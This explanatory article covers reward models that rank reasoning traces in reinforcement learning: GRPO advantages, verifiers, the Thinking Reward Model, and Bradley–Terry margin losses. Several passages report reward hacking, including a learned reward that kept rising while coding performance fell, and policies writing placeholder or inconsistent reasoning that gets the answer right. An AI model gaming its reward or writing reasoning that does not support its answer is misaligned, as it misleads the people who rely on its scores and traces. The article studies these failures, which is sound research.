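# Reward models that rank alternative reasoning trajectories in reinforcement learning

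## How a reward chooses between several chains of reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to improve reasoning in mathematics, programming and science. For these tasks, the output is a chain of reasoning, in which the model writes out its working, sometimes over thousands of words, and then gives an answer.

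In the most common setup, the reward depends only on the answer. Two chains of reasoning that reach the same answer get the same reward, even if one is a clean derivation and the other takes unnecessary steps or contains mistakes that happen to cancel out. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that rank the reasoning as well as check the answer.

### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from older work on game-playing and robotics. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains how the term applies to text. At any moment, the model's situation is the problem plus whatever it has written so far, and its possible actions are the tokens (words or fragments of words) it could write next. The policy is the rule that gives each of those tokens a probability. A *trajectory*, or trace, is one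 complete chain of reasoning, from the first token to the final answer.

In each training step, the policy attempts a problem several times, usually eight or sixteen. The attempts differ because the policy samples each token from its own probabilities. These attempts, or trajectories, form a *group*. A scorer gives each trajectory a reward, and an optimizer changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the better trajectories more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The trainer repeats this with new problems, often for thousands of steps.

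During training, a policy may answer the same question eight times. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain this repetition as a way to measure how uncertain the policy is about the problem. The training rule can compare the attempts if some succeed and others fail, but if they all fail, the policy has no successful attempt to imitate.

### What does the scoring

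The simplest scorer is a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer against a known one and returns 1 or 0. For mathematics it compares numbers or symbolic expressions, and for code it can run tests. A verifier is precise and takes little compute, but it works only when an answer or a test is already available, and it doesn't assess the reasoning before the answer.

A *reward model* is a trained model that scores or compares trajectories. The most common kind returns a single number, a scalar. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a small linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the text at the last token into a score. The reward model reads the problem and the trajectory in one pass and outputs only a number, such as 2.3, without any explanation. The score has no fixed minimum or maximum.

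A *judge* is a language model that can still generate text. Given instructions and one or more trajectories, it writes an assessment and then a score, a preference or a ranking, which a program extracts from the text. Many papers classify judges as "generative reward models". A judge can compare two trajectories directly and pick the better one, whereas the usual scalar model scores each trajectory separately, so comparing two means subtracting their scores. Some systems combine features of both by writing a critique and then using as the score the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes".

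Sources differ on whether generative or scalar reward models perform better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that includes some experiments, concludes that generative models generally beat scalar ones, probably because they can reason before giving a score. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on the standard tests. Both may be right, since the survey concerns reasoning tasks in particular, where working through a trace ought to help most. It is clearer that generative models need more compute, because they have to generate text to evaluate every trajectory in every group during a training run.

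A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a trajectory instead of the whole, and it can be a scalar model or a generative model that writes its evaluation as text.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward alone does not determine how much to change the policy. A reward of 1 provides no new information on a problem that the policy always solves, but a lot on one that it nearly always fails. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with an expected value, and the result is called the *advantage*.

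The rule that most of the work on ranking builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets the expectation from a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward to come from any point in the text. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train well, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token and the value model has to make a prediction at every token. GRPO drops the value model and uses the average of the group:

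A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one trajectory and A is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the trajectory receives the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one token's probability, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

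Training often adds a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used the penalty with a weight of 0.04. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omitted it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omitted it.

GRPO was first used with a learned reward model. The original experiment trained a policy of 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 trajectories per question, and raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The paper notes that GRPO's group comparison suits reward models well, because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Pairing GRPO with a verifier that returns 1 or 0 became popular later, with DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025.

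### Eight trajectories, worked through

Suppose the policy generates eight trajectories for a problem, and the verifier gives three of them a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group of G trajectories of which k are correct has a standard deviation of √(k(G − k))/G, which is about 0.484 here. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

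The same sum for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct traces | Advantage of each correct trace | Advantage of each wrong trace | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success earns a large advantage, and so does a lone failure, with the sign reversed. The last column matters for more than the division. Bay and Yearick prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the whole update for a problem equals the standard deviation times a contrast: the average direction that would make the correct traces more likely, minus the average direction that would make the wrong ones more likely. An even split therefore gives the contrast its greatest weight, and a unanimous group gives it none. (The proof covers the first update after sampling and sets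 the clipping and the KL penalty aside.)

In the unanimous rows, where all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the formula divides zero by zero, so standard implementations set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, so only the KL penalty, if the trainer uses one, still acts on the policy.

### Correct traces that tie

The three correct traces in the earlier group each get an advantage of +1.29, even if one is a tidy proof, another is four times as long, and the third contains a false step that did not affect the answer. The verifier cannot rank them, and GRPO reinforces every token of each by the same amount.

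In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this gives steps the wrong credit. They had a GRPO-trained policy answer 500 MATH problems, then asked another language model to split each response into steps and mark each step right or wrong without knowing whether the final answer was correct. In the correctly answered problems, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but got a positive advantage, while in the failed ones, 51.5% of the steps were right but got a negative advantage. These figures depend on the labelling model's accuracy, but the second is too large for moderate labelling error to explain it away.

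Some of this evens out over many groups. A sound step that raises the chance of a correct answer will appear more often in rewarded traces than in penalized ones, so training reinforces it on balance. But if a pointless detour leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged, traces with the detour earn the same reward on average as traces without it, so the reward does not discourage it.

In one experiment, rewarding only final answers improved a model's accuracy much more than the quality of its reasoning, as measured by a judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, used GRPO with this reward to train Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, and had the judge label the steps of its reasoning before and after training. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 55.8%, while the share of steps labelled useful rose from 54.8% to 56.8%. The average response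 grew from 5,727 tokens to 6,936.

### Groups that pass or fail together

Ties among correct trajectories waste part of the information in a group, and a tie across the whole group wastes all of it. How often the whole group ties depends on how hard the problem is for the current policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the trajectories in a group of G are all correct or all incorrect with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight trajectories, this probability is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but about 66% for one it solves 95% or 5% of the time.

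Real collections of problems include many that a model nearly always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. Raising the group size to 64 would cut that to 17% but require eight times as many samples. For 11.2% of the problems, no group size would yield a signal, because the model had solved them in all 64 recorded attempts or in none.

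That calculation assumes a fixed policy. As the policy improves during training, it begins to solve every time some problems it used to solve only sometimes, so fewer groups have mixed outcomes. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of prompts with mixed outcomes while they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 with groups of eight, and found that it fell below 40% in the later stages. On problems of medium difficulty, the share fell from about 60% to about 40%. On easy problems it was low from the start, because the model already solved most of them every time. On hard problems it stayed roughly flat, because the model began to solve some problems it had always failed about as fast as it began to solve others every time.

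Yu and colleagues measured the share of groups with identical rewards in a GRPO run on MATH, also with groups of eight. It rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, which left about 38% of groups with mixed rewards. The two teams used different data but found nearly the same share of mixed groups. Both worked with small models, though, and a trainer who keeps adding harder problems could keep that share up for longer.

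The usual remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all identical and sample more until the batch is full. The method comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, and is still in use. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026) describes a GRPO baseline that keeps sampling until it has 32 groups with differing rewards. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but the trainer also generates trajectories that it never uses. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick that represented each problem by a simple success probability, this method learned fastest of the three rules they compared but needed 3.5 times as much sampling.

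Discarding a group whose traces are all correct or all wrong also assumes that the model can learn nothing from it. Eight correct traces can still differ in the quality of their reasoning, and one of eight incorrect traces may have gone wrong only in the last line. A reward that ranked the traces would give them unequal scores, so GRPO could learn from the group.

This step is riskier than it looks because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages depend on the pattern of rewards and hardly at all on their size. If seven correct traces score 1.00 and the eighth scores 1.01, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, the same as if only the eighth had solved the problem. A 0.01 difference caused by scoring noise would therefore change the policy as much as one that reflected better reasoning.

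## What makes one chain of reasoning better than another

A language model derives X = −11 for a problem, then gives 10 as its final answer. The correct answer is 10, so the verifier returns 1, the same reward a sound derivation would get. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), a paper on models that reason about images, calls this failure *reasoning-answer inconsistency*, meaning that the answer is right but the reasoning supports a different answer or does not justify the one given. The paper also found that this failure became more common as training with answer-only rewards went on.

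This trace is clearly bad, and it has two separate faults. The derivation contains an error somewhere, and the model then ignored what it had derived. Other correct traces have neither fault but are hard to follow or three times longer than necessary. Designers of a reward that ranks reasoning have to weigh such faults against one another, so they need to define quality before they collect comparisons.

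### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

One approach tests whether the steps contribute to the final answer, regardless of whether they are correct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) proposed two such measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The experimenters cut the trace off after each token, force the policy to answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it eventually gave. They compare that probability, p_k, with the probability after the full trace, p_T:

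CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If the policy gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 at every token, CIR is zero because the reasoning didn't change that probability. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

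The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a trace gives a reader enough information to work out an answer without seeing the question. The experimenters delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The answers should match when the trace writes out its working, but if it only announces a plan to transform a matrix step by step, a model that hasn't seen the question doesn't know what the matrix is.

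Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the policy's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote any reasoning. After training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a Llama model of the same size wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, repeating a placeholder from the prompt.

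Part of the explanation is that the models did not need to reason on these tasks. The team repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning version finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct one on average. On the remaining tasks it finished 18 points ahead. Results also differed on the hardest level of MATH, where answer-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. So rewarding answers can improve the reasoning when the policy needs it to get the answer, but does not guarantee this.

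Both measures can also be used as rewards. Adding either one to the answer reward generally raised both measures but barely changed final accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning had a larger effect. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, fine-tuning on 64 solutions written by a stronger model raised SR to about 0.65 by the end of training and also improved accuracy.

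Neither measure can define good reasoning by itself. CIR is high whenever the text affects the answer, even if the text is nonsense. In one sample, on a puzzle about swapping digits in a binary string, the model trained with the CIR reward lists dozens of three-digit numbers with no visible source and then answers 557. A trace can also pass SR without containing every necessary step.

### A definition in four parts

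*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, called the ME² principle. The name stands for macro and micro, effectiveness and efficiency. "Macro" refers to how the whole trace is organized, and "micro" to its individual steps.

| | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace (macro) | The argument is coherent and stays on the problem. Faults: abrupt changes of topic, illogical shortcuts | The trace branches and checks itself only where that helps. Faults: reopening finished branches, repeated restarts |
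| Single step (micro) | Each step is valid and agrees with earlier ones. Faults: wrong arithmetic, contradictions, unsupported claims | Each step does something. Faults: repetition, filler, needless hedging |

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a competition problem with three equations: log₂(x/yz) = 1/2, log₂(y/xz) = 1/3 and log₂(z/xy) = 1/4. Two traces reach the correct answer, 33. The first converts the equations to powers of 2 and solves them by substitution. The second multiplies the three equations together, cancels every unknown, reaches the contradiction 1 = 2^(13/12) and starts again. Zhang and colleagues prefer the first trace on all four counts.

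They are right about the cancellation, since the product of the three fractions is 1/(xyz), not 1. But they are wrong to call multiplying the equations an inappropriate strategy. Done correctly, it gives xyz = 2^(−13/12), and each unknown then follows in one line because x/(yz) equals x²/(xyz). This is quicker than the substitution. The macro judgments are probably less reliable than the judgments of individual steps, because the merit of a plan depends on where it could have led, whereas a false step is a matter of fact.

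### From raw text to a preference

A reward model needs thousands of such judgments, so the team automated them, with DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model from 2025, as the judge.

The procedure first splits each trace into steps. Blank lines give an initial division, but models also put them in the middle of formulas. The team therefore counted which words most often open a block in each model family's traces, picked those that reliably signal a new step, such as "so" and "but", and merged blocks that open with other words into their neighbours.

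Next, the judge model reads the steps in order and labels each as a continuation of the previous step, a return to an earlier one, or a merger of separate branches. These labels produce a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run only from a step to later steps that build on it. To keep the prompts short, the model considers connections only to steps on the current path and the end points of other branches. A program then collapses each unbranched run of steps into a single node.

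The graph yields two shorter versions of the trace. For the macro comparison, the judge model summarizes each node in a sentence, and a tag records the node's depth and what it connects to. This outline shows where the trace branched and whether it came back. The micro comparison leaves out side explorations and uses the original wording of the main path, which consists of the node that states the final answer and everything it builds on.

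The judge then compares two traces for the same problem four times, once for each cell of the table, and gives a short reason each time. Finally, it receives the four verdicts and both full traces and gives an overall preference. Judges often favour a text because of its position, so the team ran every comparison in both orders, three times per order, and kept a pair only if the verdicts agreed and were not ties.

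The graph seems to help. When the same judge applied the same criteria to the raw traces, it declared a tie on 232 of 1,497 validation pairs and agreed with the graph-based labels on 93% of the rest. Differences in organization are apparently hard to see in thousands of words of running text. However, the strict filter removes close calls from the reward model's training and validation data, and a policy late in training may well produce mostly close calls.

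### Why both answers must be correct

Zhang and colleagues compare only traces that reach the correct answer. Their early trials also included wrong ones, which produced pairs with no clear winner. For example, a careful trace with one small slip and a wrong answer might be paired with a trace full of spurious mathematics that happened to end on the right number. Correctness tended to outweigh everything else, and the labels became inconsistent. A verifier already detects wrong answers with little compute, so a reward model that learned to do the same would not add much.

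This choice means the scores are suited to ranking correct traces and are not guaranteed to be reliable for a group in which every answer is wrong. The model's input also includes only the reasoning, not the response after it. For the trace that derives −11 and answers 10, the input would leave out the 10, so the model could lower the score only by detecting the mistake that led to −11.

### The Thinking Reward Model and its results

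The data came from 64,000 prompts in science and mathematics. Seven open models, with 1.7 to 120 billion parameters, each generated four traces per prompt. After filtering, 103,000 pairs remained for training and about 1,500 for validation. The whole process cost about $5,000, or five cents a pair. The team trained a scalar reward model, the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), from Llama-3.1-8B with the standard Bradley–Terry loss for learning from comparisons.

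TRM chose the preferred trace in 88.6% of the validation pairs. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an earlier process reward model, chose it in 62.5%, and another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, did no better than chance. The comparison favors TRM because the labels come from the same procedure that produced its training data, while the other two models were trained on a different notion of quality. A better check used human experts, who judged 400 pairs and agreed with the labels on 90.0% of those they did not call ties. Judgments from three other language models matched the labels on 86.3% to 93.0%. The labels therefore don't reflect only one judge's preferences. But agreement on which trace better fits a description of good reasoning doesn't show that the description is right.

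The paper's abstract reports two gains, both in percentage points. The first, "up to 19.3%", comes from using TRM to select traces, with no further training. Qwen3-8B wrote sixteen traces for each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, and TRM picked one per problem. Accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 44.7% for a single trace, a difference of about six problems. That baseline doesn't use the other fifteen traces, and TRM's advantage is smaller over other methods of choosing among sixteen. With the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, TRM reached 86.7% and ReasonFlux 84.7%, both up from 80.0%.

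It is still surprising that a model trained only on correct traces can pick out correct answers. Perhaps traces that digress or contradict themselves are also wrong more often. Simply preferring shorter traces might then have some of the same effect, and the comparison with two process reward models does not rule this out.

The second figure, "up to 3.9%", comes from reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 27.9% on five science and general reasoning benchmarks after training with the verifier alone, and 31.8% when TRM's score also adjusted the reward of correct traces. With ReasonFlux's score used in the same way, it averaged 29.8%, so about half of the 3.9-point gain came from having any score for the trace and the rest from using TRM's. For the two other policies, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding TRM's score improved on the verifier alone by 2.0 to 3.2 points across science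 and mathematics.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with rules that checked only the answer and the output format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It adds that retraining the reward model to keep up takes a great deal of compute and complicates training. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also favored rules wherever they applied, saying that they resist manipulation.

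DeepSeek also argued that patterns of reasoning defined by humans may keep a policy from finding better ones. The results give this some support. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and during training it began checking its work and trying alternatives, though no reward specifically targeted these behaviors. In the logarithm problem, a scorer that gave a low score to multiplying the equations as a first step would steer the policy away from the shortest solution.

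The argument about reward hacking rests on limited evidence. The example in *DeepSeek-R1* involves a helpfulness reward model trained on questions that were not reasoning problems. Its reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming contests fell. This is a warning about learned rewards, but this reward model had never learned to compare reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded one feature of the reasoning itself. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek trained R1 with an added reward for the share of words in the target language, accepting slightly worse coding results in exchange for readable text.

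Supporters of ranking mostly accept that learned rewards are less reliable than answer rewards. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, describes answer rewards as dependable but sparse and learned step rewards as informative but open to bias and hacking, and aims to add the second without giving up the first. Zhang and colleagues do this by checking the answer first. A wrong answer gets no reward, however good the reasoning, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1 depending on its TRM score. When they let the score account for up to 0.8 of the reward instead of 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter policy did about as well as with the verifier alone, so the gain depends on keeping the score's share small. Adding the score lengthened training modestly, from 44 hours to 49 on the same four GPUs.

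This arrangement stops the policy from earning reward with wrong answers, but the policy can still learn to write correct answers in whatever style TRM scores highly. When all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the small weight on the TRM score, so that score alone determines the update. DeepSeek's objection was about large-scale training, and these experiments are too small to resolve it. They ran for 300 steps on policies of at most 8 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has more than 600 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps.

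Another response is to check the reasoning without a learned scorer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did this for chess. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write its analysis in a fixed format, with candidate moves, the likely continuation and an estimated win rate for each, so that a program could extract every claim and compare it with the output of a chess engine. Answer-only GRPO raised the share of correct moves from 21.2% to 53.4%, but the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had itself rated highest fell from 96.1% to 72.1%, the same problem as in the −11 and 10 example. When training also rewarded the individual claims, that share was 97.8% and move accuracy was 53.6%. The same pattern appeared on school-level arithmetic problems.

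Reasoning can therefore improve without a loss of accuracy, and without a learned reward model. But better reasoning did not raise accuracy in the chess experiment, and the result for the CIR and SR rewards was similar, so someone who cares only about final answers could reasonably decide it isn't worth pursuing. The argument for ranking is stronger where people will read the traces to find errors or decide whether to trust an answer. The method of Kim and colleagues also requires a source of truth for each intermediate claim, which most kinds of reasoning lack.

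### Whether efficiency is part of quality

Half of ME² is about efficiency. Long traces take more compute to generate, and models handle very long texts less well, so shorter traces have practical advantages. To avoid equating efficiency with brevity, the instructions tell the judge to give credit for checks that catch errors and to mark down complicated arguments with no checks at all.

Often a check can be judged needless only after it is done. One trace in the data differentiates x³eˣ from the definition of the derivative, rechecks the limit, and then confirms the result with the product rule. The first answer was right, so neither check changed anything, but the policy could not have determined that beforehand. Training only on correct traces may make this problem worse, because the data contain many checks that found nothing and no traces in which skipping a check led to a wrong answer.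 A reward model could learn to treat checking as mostly waste. Accuracy rose in the TRM experiments, so any such effect was small there, but it could matter more on problems where mistakes are common.

Other evidence on length is mixed. R1-Zero's traces grew longer as it improved, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Yu and colleagues found that longer traces scored higher on their measures. In their smallest model, length had a correlation of 0.70 with CIR and 0.59 with SR. However, their traces could not exceed 1,024 tokens, and at that length extra words probably add reasoning steps. In the *SCOPE-RL* experiment, responses ran to several thousand tokens and grew by a fifth during training, but the share of useful steps barely changed.

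Hedging is a similar case. ME² treats needless hedging as a fault, while Jia and colleagues instructed one of their judges to credit honest handling of uncertainty. The two criteria are compatible in principle, but a policy rewarded for sounding concise may omit the doubts that a reader would most want to see.

Efficiency is worth rewarding, but the right length for a reasoning trace depends on the price of tokens and on who will read it, while the validity of a step depends on neither. This favours scoring efficiency and validity separately, or using efficiency only to rank traces that are equally sound. ME² as implemented does neither. The judge decides separately for each pair which of the four considerations should dominate, and TRM is trained only on the final verdict, so a high score may mean that the reasoning was sounder or just that it was shorter.

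## Learning score gaps from comparisons

The Thinking Reward Model scores each trace separately, but it learned from verdicts on which of two traces was better. During training, it scored both traces in a pair, and a loss function measured how badly the scores fitted the verdict. Most reward models use a loss based on Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model. This loss works well for learning which trace is better, but the verdict alone doesn't show how much better. Researchers have proposed several ways to teach reward models the size of the gap, but have tested them mostly on chat responses and only a little on reasoning traces.

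### The Bradley–Terry loss

Bradley and Terry gave each competitor a positive strength and assumed that its chance of winning equals its share of the two strengths combined. If a trace with score r has strength e^r, then

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. When trace 1 is the preferred one, the loss for the pair is

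−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

This formula depends only on the difference between the scores. If the model added 10 to the score of every trace for one problem, the loss would not change. A trace that scores 2.3 on one problem therefore isn't necessarily better than a trace that scores 1.1 on another. This arbitrary constant doesn't affect GRPO because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

GRPO depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose three traces score 3, 2 and 0. The middle trace is above the mean, so its advantage is +0.27. If the scores are 3, 1 and 0, the order is the same, but the middle trace's advantage is −0.27, and training makes that trace less likely. A reward model can therefore rank a group perfectly and still lead to advantages with the wrong sign for traces between the best and the worst.

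A gap of 0 corresponds to an even chance, a gap of 1 to a 73% preference and a gap of 3 to 95%. The size of the loss's slope at a given gap is 1 − σ(r₁ − r₂), which determines how strongly one pair trains the model to widen the gap. It is 0.50 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so a pair hardly affects training once the model scores the preferred trajectory well above the other.

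### What a win or a loss leaves out

This loss is the same whether one trace was judged slightly better or far better. In both cases, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.50 when the two scores are equal and shrinks at the same rate once the preferred trace scores higher.

In principle, a model can still learn the strength of a preference from how often verdicts disagree. If one kind of trace beats another 95% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If it wins only 60% of the time, the best gap is 0.41. But most datasets have only one final label per pair, and many developers, including those of the Thinking Reward Model, discard pairs with conflicting verdicts. The remaining data don't distinguish narrow wins from clear ones.

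Reward models also make the most mistakes on pairs of responses that are close in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, sorted its test pairs by how strongly human annotators had preferred one response. The reward model for helpfulness picked the preferred response in 80.7% of pairs labelled "significantly better", 67.5% of those labelled "better", 60.9% of those labelled "slightly better" and 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Meta argued that the distinct pairs matter most for improving a chat model. This argument is less convincing for reasoning, where all the traces in a group come from a single policy and few pairs may differ clearly in quality.

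Part of the difficulty is that annotators disagree. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale with three strengths of preference in each direction and no option for a tie. Their agreement was only 0.49, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those were far apart or where their average rounded to zero.

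Comparisons nevertheless contain finer distinctions than ratings. The same annotators had rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had equal ratings, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

### Reward collapse

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme form of this problem. It considers a reward model that learns from complete rankings of several responses to each prompt, with all scores between 0 and 1. The loss sums one term for each pair of responses, and each term depends only on the gap between their scores. A flexible enough model, trained for long enough, can minimize this loss on every prompt. The minimizing scores depend only on the number of responses and the shape of the loss, so every prompt ends up with the same set of scores.

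With three responses and the Bradley–Terry loss, the best response gets 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0, so two excellent proofs and one failure receive the same scores as three proofs evenly spaced in quality. With four responses, the loss is lowest at scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which don't distinguish between the top two responses or between the bottom two.

The proposed fix was to choose the function of the gap according to the prompt. A question about the capital of New Zealand has right and wrong answers, so its scores should gather at the two ends, which happens when the function simply adds up the gaps. Stories about a best friend vary by degrees, so their scores should spread out, which happens when the function heavily penalizes very small gaps. This reduced the collapse in experiments. However, someone has to classify the prompts, and the spread depends on the type of prompt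 rather than on how much the responses actually differ.

Collapse appears late in training, so stopping early also helps. Meta trained the *Llama 2* reward models for one pass through the data because longer training had led to overfitting. But stopping early does not add the missing information about the strength of each preference.

### Margins and weights set by hand

If annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, the loss can use it. *Llama 2* subtracted a margin m from the gap:

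−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for preference ratings from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". With a margin, the loss for a score gap equal to that margin is the same as the loss for a gap of zero without one.

Wang and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm, as a weight:

−m log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here m is 3, 2 or 1. A pair with a weight of 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data, but the weight does not require any particular gap. The table compares the push on a pair that has the strongest label. A negative gap means that the model has the order wrong.

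| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have similar effects. At a gap of 3, the weighted loss does little to widen the gap further, while the loss with the margin still widens it as strongly as the plain loss does for a pair with equal scores.

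Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy most on pairs that were easier to separate, where accuracy was already highest. This makes sense because pairs labelled as negligibly different had a margin of 0, so they were trained with the plain loss.

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on the same data, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024. They trained each reward model twice, once starting from the language model and once from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known preferences. Its Chat-Hard category, which pairs great responses with good ones, comes closest to testing close pairs. Its Reasoning category pairs correct solutions in mathematics and programming with incorrect ones.

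| Loss | Chat-Hard, from language model | Chat-Hard, from rating model | Reasoning, from language model | Reasoning, from rating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.3% | 82.9% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Margin | 78.5% | 83.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Weight | 83.5% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

On Chat-Hard, the weighted loss raised the score by about 3 points from either starting point, while the margin loss lowered it by 1.8 points from one and raised it by 0.9 from the other. Giving more weight to clear pairs helped with close ones, possibly because clear pairs have more reliable labels, so the model learns from them what annotators value and applies it elsewhere. On Reasoning, the plain loss did best from the first starting point and worst from the second, so these results don't show that strength labels reliably help a model recognize correct solutions.

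### Margins learned from the data

Strength labels cost money, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are guesses, so several teams have set the margin automatically during training. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) adjusted it according to the reward model's confidence. They argued that a good margin should separate strong responses from weak ones without exaggerating subtle differences.

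*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence from the text-generating part of the reward model. Its margin is the model's prediction loss on the rejected response minus its prediction loss on the preferred one, so the margin is large when the model would have been much more likely to write the preferred response. With this margin and extra data that the reward model helped to select, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked role-play dialogue 13% better than with the plain loss. The paper reports that gain for preferences in general, not for close pairs. The method might transfer badly to reasoning because the formula, as written, adds up the prediction loss over all tokens. A rejected trace that is a thousand tokens longer could therefore get a huge margin because of its length alone.

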